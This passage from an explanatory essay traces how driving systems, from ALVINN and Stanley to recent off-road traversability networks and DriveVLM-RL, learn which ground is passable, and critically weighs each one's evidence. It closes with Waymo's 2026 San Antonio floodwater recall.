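where *d*ᵢ is the unit's distance from the correct direction. If that direction lay midway between two units, the target was 0.98 for both, 0.80 for their outer neighbours and 0.54 for the next pair. Two slightly different views of a road thus required only slightly different outputs, which made the task easier to learn.

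Training repeated a short cycle:

1. The program took a camera image and shifted it sideways to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.75 metres to the left or right. It adjusted the steering direction for each.
2. The 15 images replaced 15 of the 200 in the current training set. Ten of those removed were the ones the network already handled best, and the program picked the other five at random.
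3. Backpropagation corrected the weights once, using all 200 images.

The shifted images taught the network to recover from mistakes, as shifted images later did for NVIDIA's network. The network also had to keep training on older images. Otherwise, on a long straight stretch, it would have lost the ability to follow curves and learned to always steer straight ahead.

The network needed about 50 training cycles, which took five minutes at 4 mph. It could then drive on parts of the road it had not encountered, at up to 20 mph, the van's top speed. Pomerleau later reported speeds of up to 55 mph.

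#### Why each kind of road had its own network

Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt access road, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. Each drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or the van reached a difficult junction. He didn't think a single network could handle every possible input accurately, partly because the useful features differ between roads. The hidden units came to detect painted lines on roads with several lanes, and road edges and road-shaped areas of even brightness on single-lane roads. The training method also made each network specific to its own road, since all 200 images soon came from wherever the person was driving.

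ALVINN was therefore a list of networks, one for each type of road. Each network had a rule that worked on new stretches of its own type, but a person had to add each type to the list by driving on it.

The van still needed a way to choose between them. Pomerleau, in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, added a second set of outputs, one for each of the 960 pixels, and trained the network to reproduce its input image as well as to steer. A few hidden units cannot hold every detail of 960 pixels. They can do fairly well on images like those in training, because such images vary in only a few ways, but they do badly on anything else. He measured the match between the input image *I* and the reconstruction *R* by their correlation:

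*ρ* = (⟨*IR*⟩ − ⟨*I*⟩⟨*R*⟩) / (*σ*(*I*) *σ*(*R*))

The angle brackets mean the average over all the pixels, and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the pixels vary. A perfect match gives *ρ* = 1, and the reconstruction error is 1 − *ρ*.

Pomerleau tested the network on a quarter mile of road that began as a single lane and became a two-lane street. The network had trained only on single-lane roads. Its reconstruction error was strongly correlated with its steering error, with a coefficient of 0.92. At a fork and on the two-lane section, it reconstructed the picture badly and steered wrongly.

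The system ran several networks on the same image and used the steering command from the one with the lowest reconstruction error. The Navlab used this method to drive on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 mph. The system could also slow the van when the error rose, and a high error from every network would indicate that none of them suited the road.

This was an early answer to the problem that a network outputs a steering command for any picture it is given. It measures how familiar a picture is, though, so intact asphalt over washed-out ground would probably not raise the error. The published test covered only one stretch of road, where the road type changed once. Pomerleau also saw a risk that reproducing the whole picture would force the hidden units to encode details irrelevant to steering, but he had not found that doing so made the driving worse.

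### Stanley

In 2004, the US defence research agency DARPA held the first Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles. No entrant completed more than 5% of the course. Five vehicles finished the second race, on 8 October 2005. The winner was Stanley, a Volkswagen Touareg that a team led by Stanford University had fitted with lasers, a camera and satellite positioning. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes how the car worked.

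Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file of 2,935 map points that marked out a corridor, along with speed limits. The corridor was between 3 and 30 metres wide, generally matching the width of the road. Stanley had to find ground it could cross inside the corridor, but it didn't have to work out which way to go or which of two tracks was the right one.

#### Labelling nearby ground with lasers

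Five lasers on the roof scanned the ground ahead, and the program sorted their measurements into the squares of a grid. If two nearby measurements in a square differed in height by more than a threshold *δ*, the program marked the square as an obstacle. It marked squares with measurements but no such pair as drivable, and squares without measurements as unknown.

In this simple form the test failed badly. With *δ* at 15 centimetres, it marked 12.6% of the drivable ground as obstacles. The program did not know the car's tilt exactly, and an error of half a degree changes the apparent height of a point 30 metres away by about 26 centimetres. The team noticed that these errors grew with the time between two measurements. Stanley therefore marked an obstacle only if

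P(|*Z*₁ − *Z*₂| > *δ*) > *α*

where *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are the two heights and *α* is a second threshold. The calculation allowed for more error the further apart in time the measurements were.

The team then used human driving to tune the thresholds. A person drove only over clear ground, and the program treated the strip under the car as drivable and the strips on either side as obstacles. Many of the side strips were flat and passable, so many of those labels were wrong, but the tuning still worked. On separate test data, the share of the driven strip that the program marked as an obstacle dropped from 12.6% to 0.002%.

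#### Extending the labels with colour

The lasers could detect obstacles about 22 metres ahead, which was far enough for 25 mph. The team thought Stanley would need to reach 35 mph, so it used a colour camera to look further. Dahlkamp, Kaehler and colleagues (2006), in *Self-supervised Monocular Road Detection in Desert Terrain*, call the method self-supervised because nobody labels the camera images. The lasers do it as the car drives:

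1. The program picks a four-sided patch of ground, usually 10 to 20 metres ahead, that the lasers have found to be entirely drivable. It works out where this patch appears in the camera image.
2. It groups the colours of the patch's pixels into a few clusters. For each cluster it stores the average colour *μ*, the spread of colours Σ, and the number of pixels *m*.
3. It compares each new cluster with the clusters already in memory. If a stored one is close enough, it merges the two. If none is, it stores the new cluster, and if the memory is full it deletes the one with the lowest pixel count.
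4. It reduces all the counts slightly, so that old colours gradually lose influence.
5. It removes the sky and marks each remaining pixel as drivable if its colour is close to a stored cluster. It keeps only the areas that connect to the original patch.

The distance between a stored cluster *i* and a new cluster *j* is

*d*(*i*, *j*) = (*μ*ᵢ − *μ*ⱼ)ᵀ (Σᵢ + Σⱼ)⁻¹ (*μ*ᵢ − *μ*ⱼ)

which is the squared difference between the averages, scaled by how much the colours vary. When the program merges two clusters, the new average is

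*μ*ᵢ ← (*m*ᵢ*μ*ᵢ + *m*ⱼ*μ*ⱼ) / (*m*ᵢ + *m*ⱼ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program used only brightness. A stored cluster has an average of 100, a new one has an average of 108, and both have a variance of 64. Their distance is 8²/128 = 0.5, so the program merges them if the limit is 1. With 3,000 stored pixels and 1,000 new ones, the average moves to 102. Grass with an average of 160 and the same variance would be at a distance of about 28 from the original cluster, so the program would store it separately. Merging lets Stanley follow slow changes in the light, and storing new clusters lets it cope with a sudden change of surface.

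At the qualifying event, Stanley drove from pavement onto grass. While the patch in front of the car was all pavement, the program marked the grass as not drivable. Once the car moved onto the grass, the program marked it as drivable within a second and still marked hay bales as obstacles. In a talk on such systems, the robotics researcher Hadsell used the term near-to-far learning, in which a reliable short-range module supplies labels for one with a wider view. Some of the systems in the talk got their labels by hitting things with a bumper.

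Lieb, Lookingbill and Thrun's *Adaptive Road Following using Self-Supervised Learning and Reverse Optical Flow* (2005) describes a related Stanford method that used no lasers. The method relied on the vehicle already being on the road, and searched the current image for areas that looked like the road it had just covered. If the vehicle had drifted off, the method would presumably have learned what the verge looked like, because it had no separate check like Stanley's lasers.

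#### Results on the course

Thrun and colleagues measured how much of the drivable ground the colour method found in images from the 2004 course:

| Distance ahead | Flat desert roads | Mountain roads |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 90% | 88% |
| 20–35 m | 91% | 87% |
| 35–50 m | 88% | 80% |
| Over 50 m | 69% | 55% |

The method's rate of false positives (other ground marked as drivable) was 3.7% on the flat roads and 2.6% in the mountains. Another method, which also learned from examples of undrivable ground, did better on flat roads but worse in the mountains. The team chose the colour clusters because they worked without such examples, which are hard to find on an open lakebed. Stanley's method erred toward too narrow a rule, since it rejected any colour unlike those the lasers had recently marked as drivable, although learning from positive examples alone can also produce too broad a rule.

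Because of such mistakes, the team did not let the camera steer. If the colour method found no drivable path within 40 metres, Stanley slowed to 25 mph and relied on the lasers. Even this limited role probably mattered. Stanley finished in 6 hours and 54 minutes, and Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera it would have taken about 7 hours and 5 minutes and might have lost to Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm. Dahlkamp and colleagues say their analysis of the race logs proves that Stanley could not have won without the camera.

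Following the corridor alone would not have been enough either. In Beer Bottle Pass, the hardest part of the course, Stanley drove on average 66 centimetres to the right of the corridor's centre because a bank of earth extended into the corridor. The team suspects that driving down the centre would have been fatal in many places. On desert roads, Stanley also estimated the positions of the road's two sides and steered to stay midway between them, since rocks, brush and fence posts are mostly at the sides.

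Stanley's height test is a rule in the strict sense. It has a few adjustable numbers and applies to pavement, gravel, grass or anything else, without a list of surfaces. The colour model is a short list, but the program continually rewrites it using the height test. The program therefore counts distant ground as "road" if its colour resembles that of ground the car has just found it can cross. In 2005, Stanley was already doing something like revising a concept while using it, though only for colours. Voss and Jovanović object that trained networks cannot do this.

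The rule could also be wrong. Stanley could not distinguish tall grass from rocks because height doesn't reveal whether something is soft, a problem much like that of the newspaper and the rock in Daylight's example. When planning a path, it treated unknown ground as drivable so it would not swerve around gaps in its map or shiny surfaces such as puddles. This was sensible on a desert course that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could complete, but it would have been dangerous on a flooded lane, because a laser that gets no reading from the water can't measure its depth. Stanley also could not drive in traffic.

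### PilotNet

PilotNet received less explicit guidance than Stanley, because it learned only from steering and no part of it tested the ground. Bojarski and colleagues used three cameras to collect the training images but only the central one to drive. The network had nine layers. The first applied a fixed adjustment to the image, the next five detected patterns in it, and the last three turned the results into a steering command. However, the team says there was no clear division between finding features and steering.

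People still shaped what the network learned by keeping only recordings in which the driver stayed in a lane and including extra images of curves. The 72 hours of driving already covered unpaved roads, residential streets, tunnels, fog, rain and snow.

Before the road tests, the team ran the network in a simulator built from about 100 miles of recorded driving. The simulator counted an intervention whenever the virtual car was more than a metre from the centre of the lane, and assumed that each one would take a driver six seconds:

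autonomy = 1 − (6 × number of interventions) / (seconds of driving)

On a typical drive, the car drove itself 98% of the time. If takeovers on real roads also lasted six seconds, that would mean about 12 takeovers an hour. The car also drove 10 miles on the Garden State Parkway, a divided highway, without a takeover.

#### What the network responded to

To find out what the network had learned, the team looked at its feature maps, which record how strongly each pattern detector responds at each place in the image. The maps from the first two layers clearly followed the outline of an unpaved road in one picture. When the picture showed a forest with no road, they contained mostly noise. Bojarski and colleagues conclude that the network learned to detect useful road features by itself, since nobody had given it the outline of a road.

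Two pictures are not much evidence for this. People also judged by eye that the maps show an outline, and many simple edge detectors would respond to the border between a dirt road and grass, whether or not they were meant to find roads. A forest is full of small edges, so its maps would look noisy anyway. Running the same pictures through an untrained network would be a good control, but the team does not describe doing this.

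A follow-up provides better evidence. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, developed a way to highlight the parts of an image that most affect the steering. They average the feature maps in each of the five pattern-finding layers, which gives one map *A*ₗ for each layer *l*. Starting from the top layer, with *M*₅ = *A*₅, they enlarge the result to the size of the layer below and multiply the two:

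*M*ₗ = *A*ₗ × enlarged *M*ₗ₊₁

The process continues down to the original image. A place stays bright only if it was active in every layer, so edges that activate the early layers but not the later ones fade out.

In one street scene, the method highlighted lane lines and the bases of cars but not a nearly horizontal line from a pedestrian crossing. On a road without paint, it highlighted the cars parked along the side, and in another picture, the grass at the edge. It also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, though the team believed the training data contained no such vehicle.

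The researchers then tested whether these regions controlled the steering. In a sample of 200 images, they shifted the highlighted regions sideways, along with a 30-pixel margin around them, and left everything else in place. The steering changed in proportion to the shift, by nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image. It changed much less when they shifted only the background.

This shows that the highlighted grass and cars affected the output. It nearly meets Freiesleben's second condition for saying that part of a network represents a concept, but falls short because the team altered the picture and not the network. The team also reported the median over the 200 images, which could hide a minority of scenes in which something else controlled the steering.

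Neither paper tests PilotNet on a kind of ground missing from its training. The recordings included unpaved roads, so the unpaved road doesn't count. The construction vehicle may count as something new, but highlighting it doesn't show that PilotNet could steer safely around it. Given the picture of the forest, PilotNet would still have produced a steering command, and it had nothing like ALVINN's reconstruction error to show that the command was worthless. The team acknowledged in 2017 that the system needed major improvements before it could drive without human intervention.

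### What people had to supply

| System | What people supplied | What the system found | What could change while it drove itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALVINN | Steering, and a separate drive for each kind of road | Which edges, lines or areas to steer by | Which network was in control |
| Stanley | The height test, the route, and some driving to tune the thresholds | The thresholds and the colours of drivable ground | The colours, but not the height test |
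| PilotNet | Steering, in recordings that people had selected | Which visual features to steer by | Nothing in its weights |

Each team gave its system a standard for being right, but no description of what a road looks like and no list of roads. For ALVINN and PilotNet, the standard was where a person steered. For Stanley, it was mainly whether the ground was flat enough. These standards correspond to different meanings of "road". Stanley's is a crude version of traversability. A person's steering also reflects traversability, along with the law, the traffic and where the person wanted to go, but the network receives only a single number, without the reasons for it.

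On an open lakebed, Stanley's lasers would have found drivable ground in every direction, and only DARPA's corridor made one strip of it the road. A steering network would have copied whatever route people drove across it. Confusing drivable ground with road would be more serious on wet concrete. Freshly smoothed concrete would pass the height test, and if it resembled the surface leading up to it, the colour model would extend the road across it. A steering network would avoid the concrete only if it had learned from drivers who avoided it.

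## Current results on off-road terrain and in unfamiliar places

NVIDIA's team did not test PilotNet on kinds of ground that were missing from its training data. Other researchers have since come closer to such a test, using photographs from another country, off-road scenes in unusual weather and robots in woodland. They usually score a network by intersection over union (IoU), which measures how closely the network's output overlaps with the annotators' labels.

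Suppose that a picture has 1,000 pixels and the annotators marked 400 of them as passable. A network marks 420, including 380 of the annotators' pixels. It has marked 40 pixels wrongly and missed 20, so

IoU for "passable" = 380 / (380 + 40 + 20) = 86.4%

For "impassable", the network got 560 pixels right and made the same 60 errors, so the IoU is 560/620, or 90.3%. The average of the two classes' IoUs, called mean IoU, is 88.3%. The network labelled 94% of the pixels correctly, so IoU is the stricter measure.

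The score also counts every pixel equally. It is the same whether the 40 wrongly marked pixels form a thin strip along a verge, which a car may never touch, or cover a ditch across the track, which the car may drive into.

### Indian roadsides

An early test of this kind used street scenes from in and around Bangalore and Hyderabad. Varma and colleagues gave flat ground three labels. "Road" meant ground that was safe to drive on, "drivable fallback" meant ground that a car could use but not safely, and "non-drivable fallback" covered the rest. To calibrate the annotators, the team had them relabel Cityscapes images until their labels matched the originals more than 95% of the time. Some Indian scenes were still ambiguous, so the team arranged the labels in four levels, merging the most easily confused ones so that the broadest level has only seven labels.

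The fall from 98% to 72% for "road" was one of the smaller drops for the network trained on European streets. Its IoU for pavements fell from 84% to 22%, and its average over 16 labels fell from 76% to 34%. A network trained on Indian streets and tested on Cityscapes did better, averaging 49%, but its 81% for "road" was only about as good as the fixed guess made without using the picture.

Another network was trained on the Berkeley Deep Drive collection, which includes night scenes, raindrops and reflections in the windscreen. It scored 83% for "road" on the Indian images, 11 points more than the Cityscapes network, though its average over all 16 labels was no better. The variety of its training images may have helped it recognise roads, but Varma and colleagues did not test this explanation.

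Networks trained on the Indian images soon improved. In a 2018 competition, the best entry averaged 74.3% over 26 labels, compared with 66.6% for the team's own network. With the seven broad labels, the best entries reached about 90%. Because these networks were trained on local images, their scores don't measure how well a network copes without local training. Even with it, the team's network often confused drivable ground, non-drivable ground and vegetation.

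*Solving Scene Understanding for Autonomous Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (2025) describes a later edition of the dataset with 20,000 images. Its broadest labels include "drivable" and "non-drivable". Researchers working on off-road driving often use only this distinction, classifying ground by whether a vehicle can cross it rather than whether it is a road.

### OT-Drive

*OT-Drive* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that marks passable ground in off-road scenes. The paper starts from the problem that any collection of images covers only a few of the possible combinations of weather, time of day and road type. A collection may include snow, night and dirt roads but no dirt road on a snowy night.

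#### Building a scene from known parts

OT-Drive estimates the three factors separately. It uses a network of the CLIP type to compare the picture with a phrase for each kind of weather, each time of day and each road type. It then multiplies the results:

P(scene | image) ≈ P(weather | image) × P(time | image) × P(road type | image)

For example, if the system assigns probabilities of 0.9 to snow, 0.8 to night and 0.7 to a dirt road, it assigns the combination a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50, even if no training image showed all three together. Other combinations account for the remaining probability.

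For each combination *s*, the system has two stored lists of numbers, one for passable ground and one for impassable ground. A text network produced them from the description of the scene. The system averages them according to the probabilities:

anchor = Σₛ P(*s* | image) × stored list for *s*

The two resulting "anchors" indicate roughly what passable and impassable ground should look like in this particular scene.

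#### Combining colour and shape

OT-Drive also uses surface normals, which give the direction each patch of ground faces. They point straight up on a level track and tilt on the side of a ditch. Snow can hide the colour of a track without changing its slope, and darkness affects a camera more than a laser.

Colour and shape produce very different lists of numbers, so OT-Drive matches each to the anchors instead of comparing the two directly. It does this by optimal transport, a method for moving quantities from one arrangement to another over the smallest total distance. The distance between an image patch and an anchor is 1 minus their cosine similarity. A preliminary estimate fixes how much of the image should go to each anchor.

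Here is a small example with invented costs, in which the preliminary estimate is that half the image is passable.

| Patch | Cost as passable | Cost as impassable | Cheapest plan overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.6 | Passable |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | Passable |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | Impassable |
| D | 0.6 | 0.3 | Impassable |

Taken alone, patch C is closer to "passable". But only two patches can be passable, and A and B fit better, so the best overall assignment labels C impassable. The actual calculation can divide a patch between the anchors. OT-Drive does this once for colour and once for shape, then averages the two results. The method should help when one patch looks odd but the scene as a whole is clear. But if the preliminary estimate is wrong, the method will spread that error over the patches.

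#### Scores on unseen combinations

Zhao and colleagues compared OT-Drive with three earlier systems on two off-road datasets, ORFD and ORAD-3D, and kept some combinations of factors out of training. OFF-Net and M2F2-Net use colour and shape, and ROD uses colour alone. Each table cell gives the mean IoU on familiar combinations, then on unseen ones.

| System | Trained and tested on ORFD | Trained and tested on ORAD-3D | Trained on ORFD, tested on ORAD-3D |
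|---|---|---|---|
| OFF-Net | 92.3% → 68.4% | 88.3% → 85.8% | 88.2% → 72.9% |
| M2F2-Net | 91.3% → 69.0% | 89.6% → 86.7% | 88.0% → 75.8% |
| ROD | 93.7% → 88.8% | 77.3% → 69.4% | 80.7% → 75.7% |
| OT-Drive | 95.4% → 95.2% | 90.9% → 89.9% | 89.7% → 89.8% |

OT-Drive's scores barely dropped on unseen combinations. The older systems' scores dropped by up to 24 points, often because the systems marked flat ground beside a gravel or dirt road as passable, much as the Cityscapes network had done in India.

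The unseen part of ORFD has only two scenes, with about 700 images in total, and the unseen part of ORAD-3D has four. Images from one scene resemble each other, so the number of independent tests is closer to the number of scenes than to the number of images. ROD came second on the unseen ORFD scenes and last on the unseen ORAD-3D scenes, which suggests that the ranking depends a lot on which scenes are in the test. Zhao and colleagues report a lead of 14 points on the four unseen scenes when moving between datasets, but the lead was about 4 points over all 26 scenes in that test.

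Zhao and colleagues also tested simpler versions of their system. Without any of the new parts, it scored 73.1% on the unseen ORFD scenes. Adding scene anchors, which describe the scene in language, raised this to 94.1%. Optimal transport added less than a tenth of a point, and estimating weather, time and road type separately added one more point. The paper emphasises these last two ideas, but most of the improvement came from the scene anchors.

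The system relies on a list that people wrote. If the list had four kinds of weather, three times of day and five road types, its 12 entries would cover 60 combinations. That is shorter than a list of all 60, but people still have to list the possible values of each factor. The probabilities for weather have to add up to 1, so the system must describe a cloud of volcanic ash as some mixture of the kinds of weather on its list. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they use a "predefined closed-set scene space" and hope to replace it with the broader knowledge of large multimodal models.

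The system might still work in a scene with unlisted features, because it also processes the colour and shape of the ground. The tests don't show whether it would, because every "unseen" scene was a new combination of listed features, such as types of weather and ground.

### Wild Visual Navigation

Zhao and colleagues needed people to label thousands of images. A robot can instead get labels by sensing the ground, as Stanley did with its lasers. *Wild Visual Navigation* (Mattamala, Frey and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach on ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and builds on a system first described in *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation* (2023). A person steers the robot by remote control for a few minutes while it trains a small network on board.

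The robot rates the ground by how well it manages to move as commanded. If the commanded forward and sideways speeds are *c*ₓ and *c*ᵧ, and the actual ones are *v*ₓ and *v*ᵧ, the error is

*e* = ½[(*c*ₓ − *v*ₓ)² + (*c*ᵧ − *v*ᵧ)²]

and, after some smoothing, the score is

*τ* = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*e* − *e*₀)))

A score of 1 means fully passable and 0 means impassable. The constant *e*₀ is the error at which the score is one half, and *k* sets how sharply the score changes around that error. With illustrative values of *k* = 20 and *e*₀ = 0.1, the ground scores 0.87 if a robot told to walk at 1 metre per second manages 0.9, and 0.01 if it manages only 0.2.

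The program then works out where the strip of ground the robot has just crossed appears in earlier camera images. A pretrained DINO network computes 384 numbers for each pixel of those images, and the program averages them within each of about 100 segments per image. The small network learns to predict *τ* from a segment's 384 averages, so it can rate ground the robot has not yet reached.

#### Ground the robot has not touched

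The robot has direct evidence only about ground it has walked on. If it treated everything else as impassable, it would learn to avoid grass just beyond its own footprints, but if it ignored everything else, it would not learn to avoid trees.

Mattamala and colleagues solved this with a method similar to the one Pomerleau used to choose between ALVINN's networks. Part of the small network learns to reproduce the numbers for segments the robot has walked on. It can reproduce similar segments well, which gives them a confidence *c* near 1, and does badly on unfamiliar ones, which get a *c* near 0. The training error for an untouched segment is

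(1 − *c*) × (predicted score − 0)²

Grass that resembles the grass under the robot's feet therefore has almost no effect, while a tree trunk counts fully as impassable. This assumes that unfamiliar ground is bad. A robot that had walked only on grass would probably avoid a paved path until someone led it onto one.

#### Woodland, grass and mud

In a park in Oxford, the system's first predictions were poor after 21 seconds of training, but after two minutes it could distinguish the dirt from a tree. In woodland, a person steered the robot over dirt and grass for two minutes, then deliberately set eight goals behind trees. The robot reached all eight.

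Wild Visual Navigation also recognised tall grass as passable. Two methods that relied on the shape of the ground treated the grass as an obstacle, the same mistake that Stanley made. Indoors, another shape-based method marked closed glass doors as passable, while Wild Visual Navigation correctly marked them as impassable.

In another experiment, a person led the robot along a gravel footpath for less than two minutes. The team then switched off learning and let the robot follow the path in three runs of 0.5 to 1.4 kilometres. It mostly stayed in the middle and avoided the grass, although it could have walked there. The demonstration had therefore taught it not only what it could cross but also where the person wanted it to go, which is closer to what people mean by "road". The robot sometimes mistook patches of mud for the path, and someone had to intervene. People also guided it at junctions.

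Much of the training speed comes from the pretrained features. Mattamala and colleagues compared choosing training samples at random with choosing them by texture. The predictions differed little, and they concluded that most of the useful information was already in the DINO features. The small network only had to learn which of those features went with easy walking. It also shared the features' weaknesses, so if mud and gravel have similar features, two minutes of training may not teach it to tell them apart. These results come from a handful of runs, and the team judged many of the predictions by eye.

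### Learning more terrain without forgetting

A network that keeps learning tends to lose what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A robot that moves from grass to sand may do worse when it returns to the grass. *Continual Learning for Traversability Prediction with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation* (Lee et al., 2025) describes a method that trains a second model to generate imitations of past experience. The robot practices on these imitations, so it doesn't need to store old data.

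Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments*, instead store 200 representations from earlier terrain, chosen to differ from each other as much as possible. They tested the system, COTRATE, on 11 kinds of terrain with two robots, the four-legged Spot and the four-wheeled Husky. The stored examples raised the system's IoU for terrain ratings in Spot's camera images from 8% to 33%. That is still low, although the system had to rate similar surfaces differently, not just separate passable ground from obstacles.

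COTRATE also measures in more detail how the ground affects the robot. One network compresses readings from the motors and motion sensors into 16 numbers, and the ground scores higher the closer these are to the numbers from five minutes on a smooth surface. A second network, built on DINOv3 features, learns to predict that score from camera images.

Hindel and colleagues compared the routes by the effort they cost the robot:

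effort = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ × Δ*s*ᵢ

Here Δ*s*ᵢ is the length of each stretch and *u*ᵢ is its difficulty, rated from 0 to 1 using the average motor current. In one environment, Spot's effort averaged 10.0 when the planner took the shortest path, 9.6 with Wild Visual Navigation and 7.0 with COTRATE. Another method scored 7.1, too close to COTRATE to separate the two. The comparison somewhat favours COTRATE, because it had also learned from motor readings. Wild Visual Navigation sent the Husky over gravel as readily as over asphalt, perhaps because a robot can keep to its commanded speed on both.

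The clearest result comes from a forest beside a gravel path. The Husky drove over low branches without much trouble, but Spot's legs got stuck in them. After training, the Husky's system gave the forest a medium score and the robot took a shortcut through it, while Spot's system gave it a low score and Spot went around on the gravel. Each score was right for its robot, so a single set of labelled photographs probably could not have served both.

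#### Borrowing another vehicle's experience

A robot can learn from drives made by another vehicle. In *FLINT*, Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues (2026) trained a system on 49 drives by an all-terrain vehicle and used it on a Husky robot in forest and on gravel. They kept a DINOv3 network unchanged and trained only a small addition with about 198,000 weights, fewer than PilotNet had. The system used one colour camera and processed nearly 15 images a second on an ordinary processor.

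The study compared three ways of turning a drive into labels. The simplest marked only the strip that the wheels would cover in the next two seconds. The second used SAM 3 to find whole surfaces, such as a dirt trail, and marked a surface as passable if the strip covered at least 5% of it. The third did something similar with groups of patches that looked alike. A fourth version learned from 2,952 hand-labelled images.

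All four versions drove the same route on the same day, covering 4.47 kilometres in total. The two that extended the label from the wheel tracks to the whole surface needed fewer interventions than the version trained on human labels. The best version drove itself for 99% of the route. The version trained only on wheel tracks needed frequent interventions, probably because its training labels marked parts of the trail as impassable only because the wheels had missed them.

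A single day's driving with one run for each version is weak evidence for the exact ranking. It does show that a system can learn which ground is passable on one vehicle and apply that knowledge on another, without human labels for each image. Bonilla and colleagues warn that a vehicle heavy enough to crush a bush will label it as passable, and a smaller robot trained on those labels may then drive into it. People also still supplied the list of 11 kinds of thing that SAM 3 searched for, including "tall grass", "mud" and "puddle".

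### New towns and new countries

Finding passable ground is only part of driving in an unfamiliar place. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated cars could complete whole routes in towns where they had never driven. The cars learned by trying actions and adjusting their behaviour according to a reward, a method called reinforcement learning.

The team's own method uses AI models that process both images and language to help set the reward. One compares an overhead view of the scene with descriptions of safe and dangerous driving. When a detector finds something like a cyclist ahead, a larger model estimates the danger from several images. The finished driving system runs without these models, so they don't slow it down.

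All the cars trained in one simulated town, Town 2. The table gives the share of test routes they completed successfully, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Town 2 (training) | Town 1 | Town 3 | Town 4 | Town 5 | Average of new towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 40% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 7% | 14.3% |
| VLM-RL | 40% | 3% | 7% | 17% | 0% | 6.8% |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57% | 3% | 10% | 7% | 3% | 5.8% |

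The team's method performed best in the training town and worst on average in the new ones, though the gap between 5.8% and 6.8% is too small to mean much. Huang and colleagues emphasise that its collisions were less severe, happening at an average of 4.9 km/h in the new towns, against about 11 km/h for the other two methods. The lower speed makes collisions less dangerous, but it does not make the car able to drive in those towns.

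These failures may have had causes other than not recognising a road. The cars received a view from above as well as a camera image, which gave them more help with the layout than a real driver gets. Traffic accounted for many of the failures in Town 2, where the three methods completed 70% to 90% of the routes when there were no other vehicles. Huang and colleagues did not report results without traffic for the new towns, which include Town 4, with motorways, and Town 5, with roads on several levels, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from unfamiliar roads and how much from traffic.

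Training in a single town is also an extreme case. Robotaxi companies can train on driving data from many cities. Huang and colleagues cite 2025 press reports that Waymo had expanded to several American cities, and that Baidu's service, Apollo Go, had reached 22 cities and launched in Dubai and Abu Dhabi.

Such expansion is evidence that learned driving systems can work in new places, but not that they can do so without preparation. Waymo needs detailed maps of an area before it opens a service there. A company can also record local driving and retrain its networks before it carries passengers. A list of cities therefore doesn't show how much of a system's success came from the existing network and how much from local data.

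To separate a system's initial ability in a new place from the effect of local training, a company would have to publish how the system performed when it first arrived, how much local data the company then added, and how much that data helped. Varma and colleagues made this comparison for a narrower task, labelling photographs. They tested the same network design with and without training on Indian images.

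## Flooded, closed and unfinished roads: robotaxi failures

Waymo maps a city's streets in detail before it carries passengers there, but a map made earlier cannot show that a street has since flooded or that a work crew has just closed a ramp. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, drove into floodwater and was swept into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles, its whole driverless fleet at the time. Because Waymo owns all the cars and can change their software and maps remotely, they did not have to go to a garage.

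It would be natural to assume that the car mistook a river for a road, but the recall filing describes a different mistake.

### What the car detected in San Antonio

American manufacturers have to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) is Waymo's own account of the defect, not the result of an independent investigation. According to the report, the car came to an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo describes the general defect as a risk that, on faster roads, its cars might slow down but not stop when they detect a lane that may be too flooded to cross.

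So the car did detect the water, and its software even registered that the lane might be impassable. The mistake was to drive into the water anyway. Waymo has an interest in how people understand the accident, but this account is hardly flattering to the company.

The report doesn't explain why the car kept going. The software may have underestimated the chance that the lane was impassable, or its threshold for stopping may have been too high. Waymo left the report's cause field blank and did not give the water's depth.

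A simple calculation shows how a car could make this mistake without misperceiving anything. Let *p* be the probability that the lane is impassable, *L* the harm from driving into deep water, and *S* the cost of stopping for water that turns out to be shallow. Stopping is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*S*, which means when

*p* > *S* / (*S* + *L*)

Suppose *L* is 99 and *S* is 1. The car should stop if there is more than a 1% chance that the lane is impassable. But stopping on a fast road is more dangerous, because another driver may hit the car from behind. If that raises *S* to 11, the threshold rises to 10%. A car that estimated the chance at 5% would stop on a quiet street and continue on a fast road. These numbers are invented, and Waymo has not said that its software works this way, but something similar might explain why the defect concerned only faster roads.

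Slowing down makes sense for a puddle that may hide a pothole, but it doesn't stop a car from floating. A car floats when the water it displaces weighs as much as it does. If it has mass *M* and an underside of area *A*, and no water leaks in, this happens when the water rises above the underside by

*d* = *M* / (*ρA*)

where *ρ* is the density of water, 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre. For a two-tonne car with an underside of eight square metres, *d* is 25 centimetres, whatever the car's speed. A strong current can push the car sideways even earlier, because the tyres lose grip as the water lifts it.

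The San Antonio accident is therefore weak evidence that the software could not tell a road from a river, and stronger evidence that it handled uncertainty badly when judging whether the ground was passable.

### The interim fix and the floods in Atlanta

On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars out of more situations where they might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. Traffic Technology Today described the recall as an over-the-air software update. The changes did reach the cars remotely, but according to Waymo's filing, they changed where and when the cars could drive and did not change how a car responds to water.

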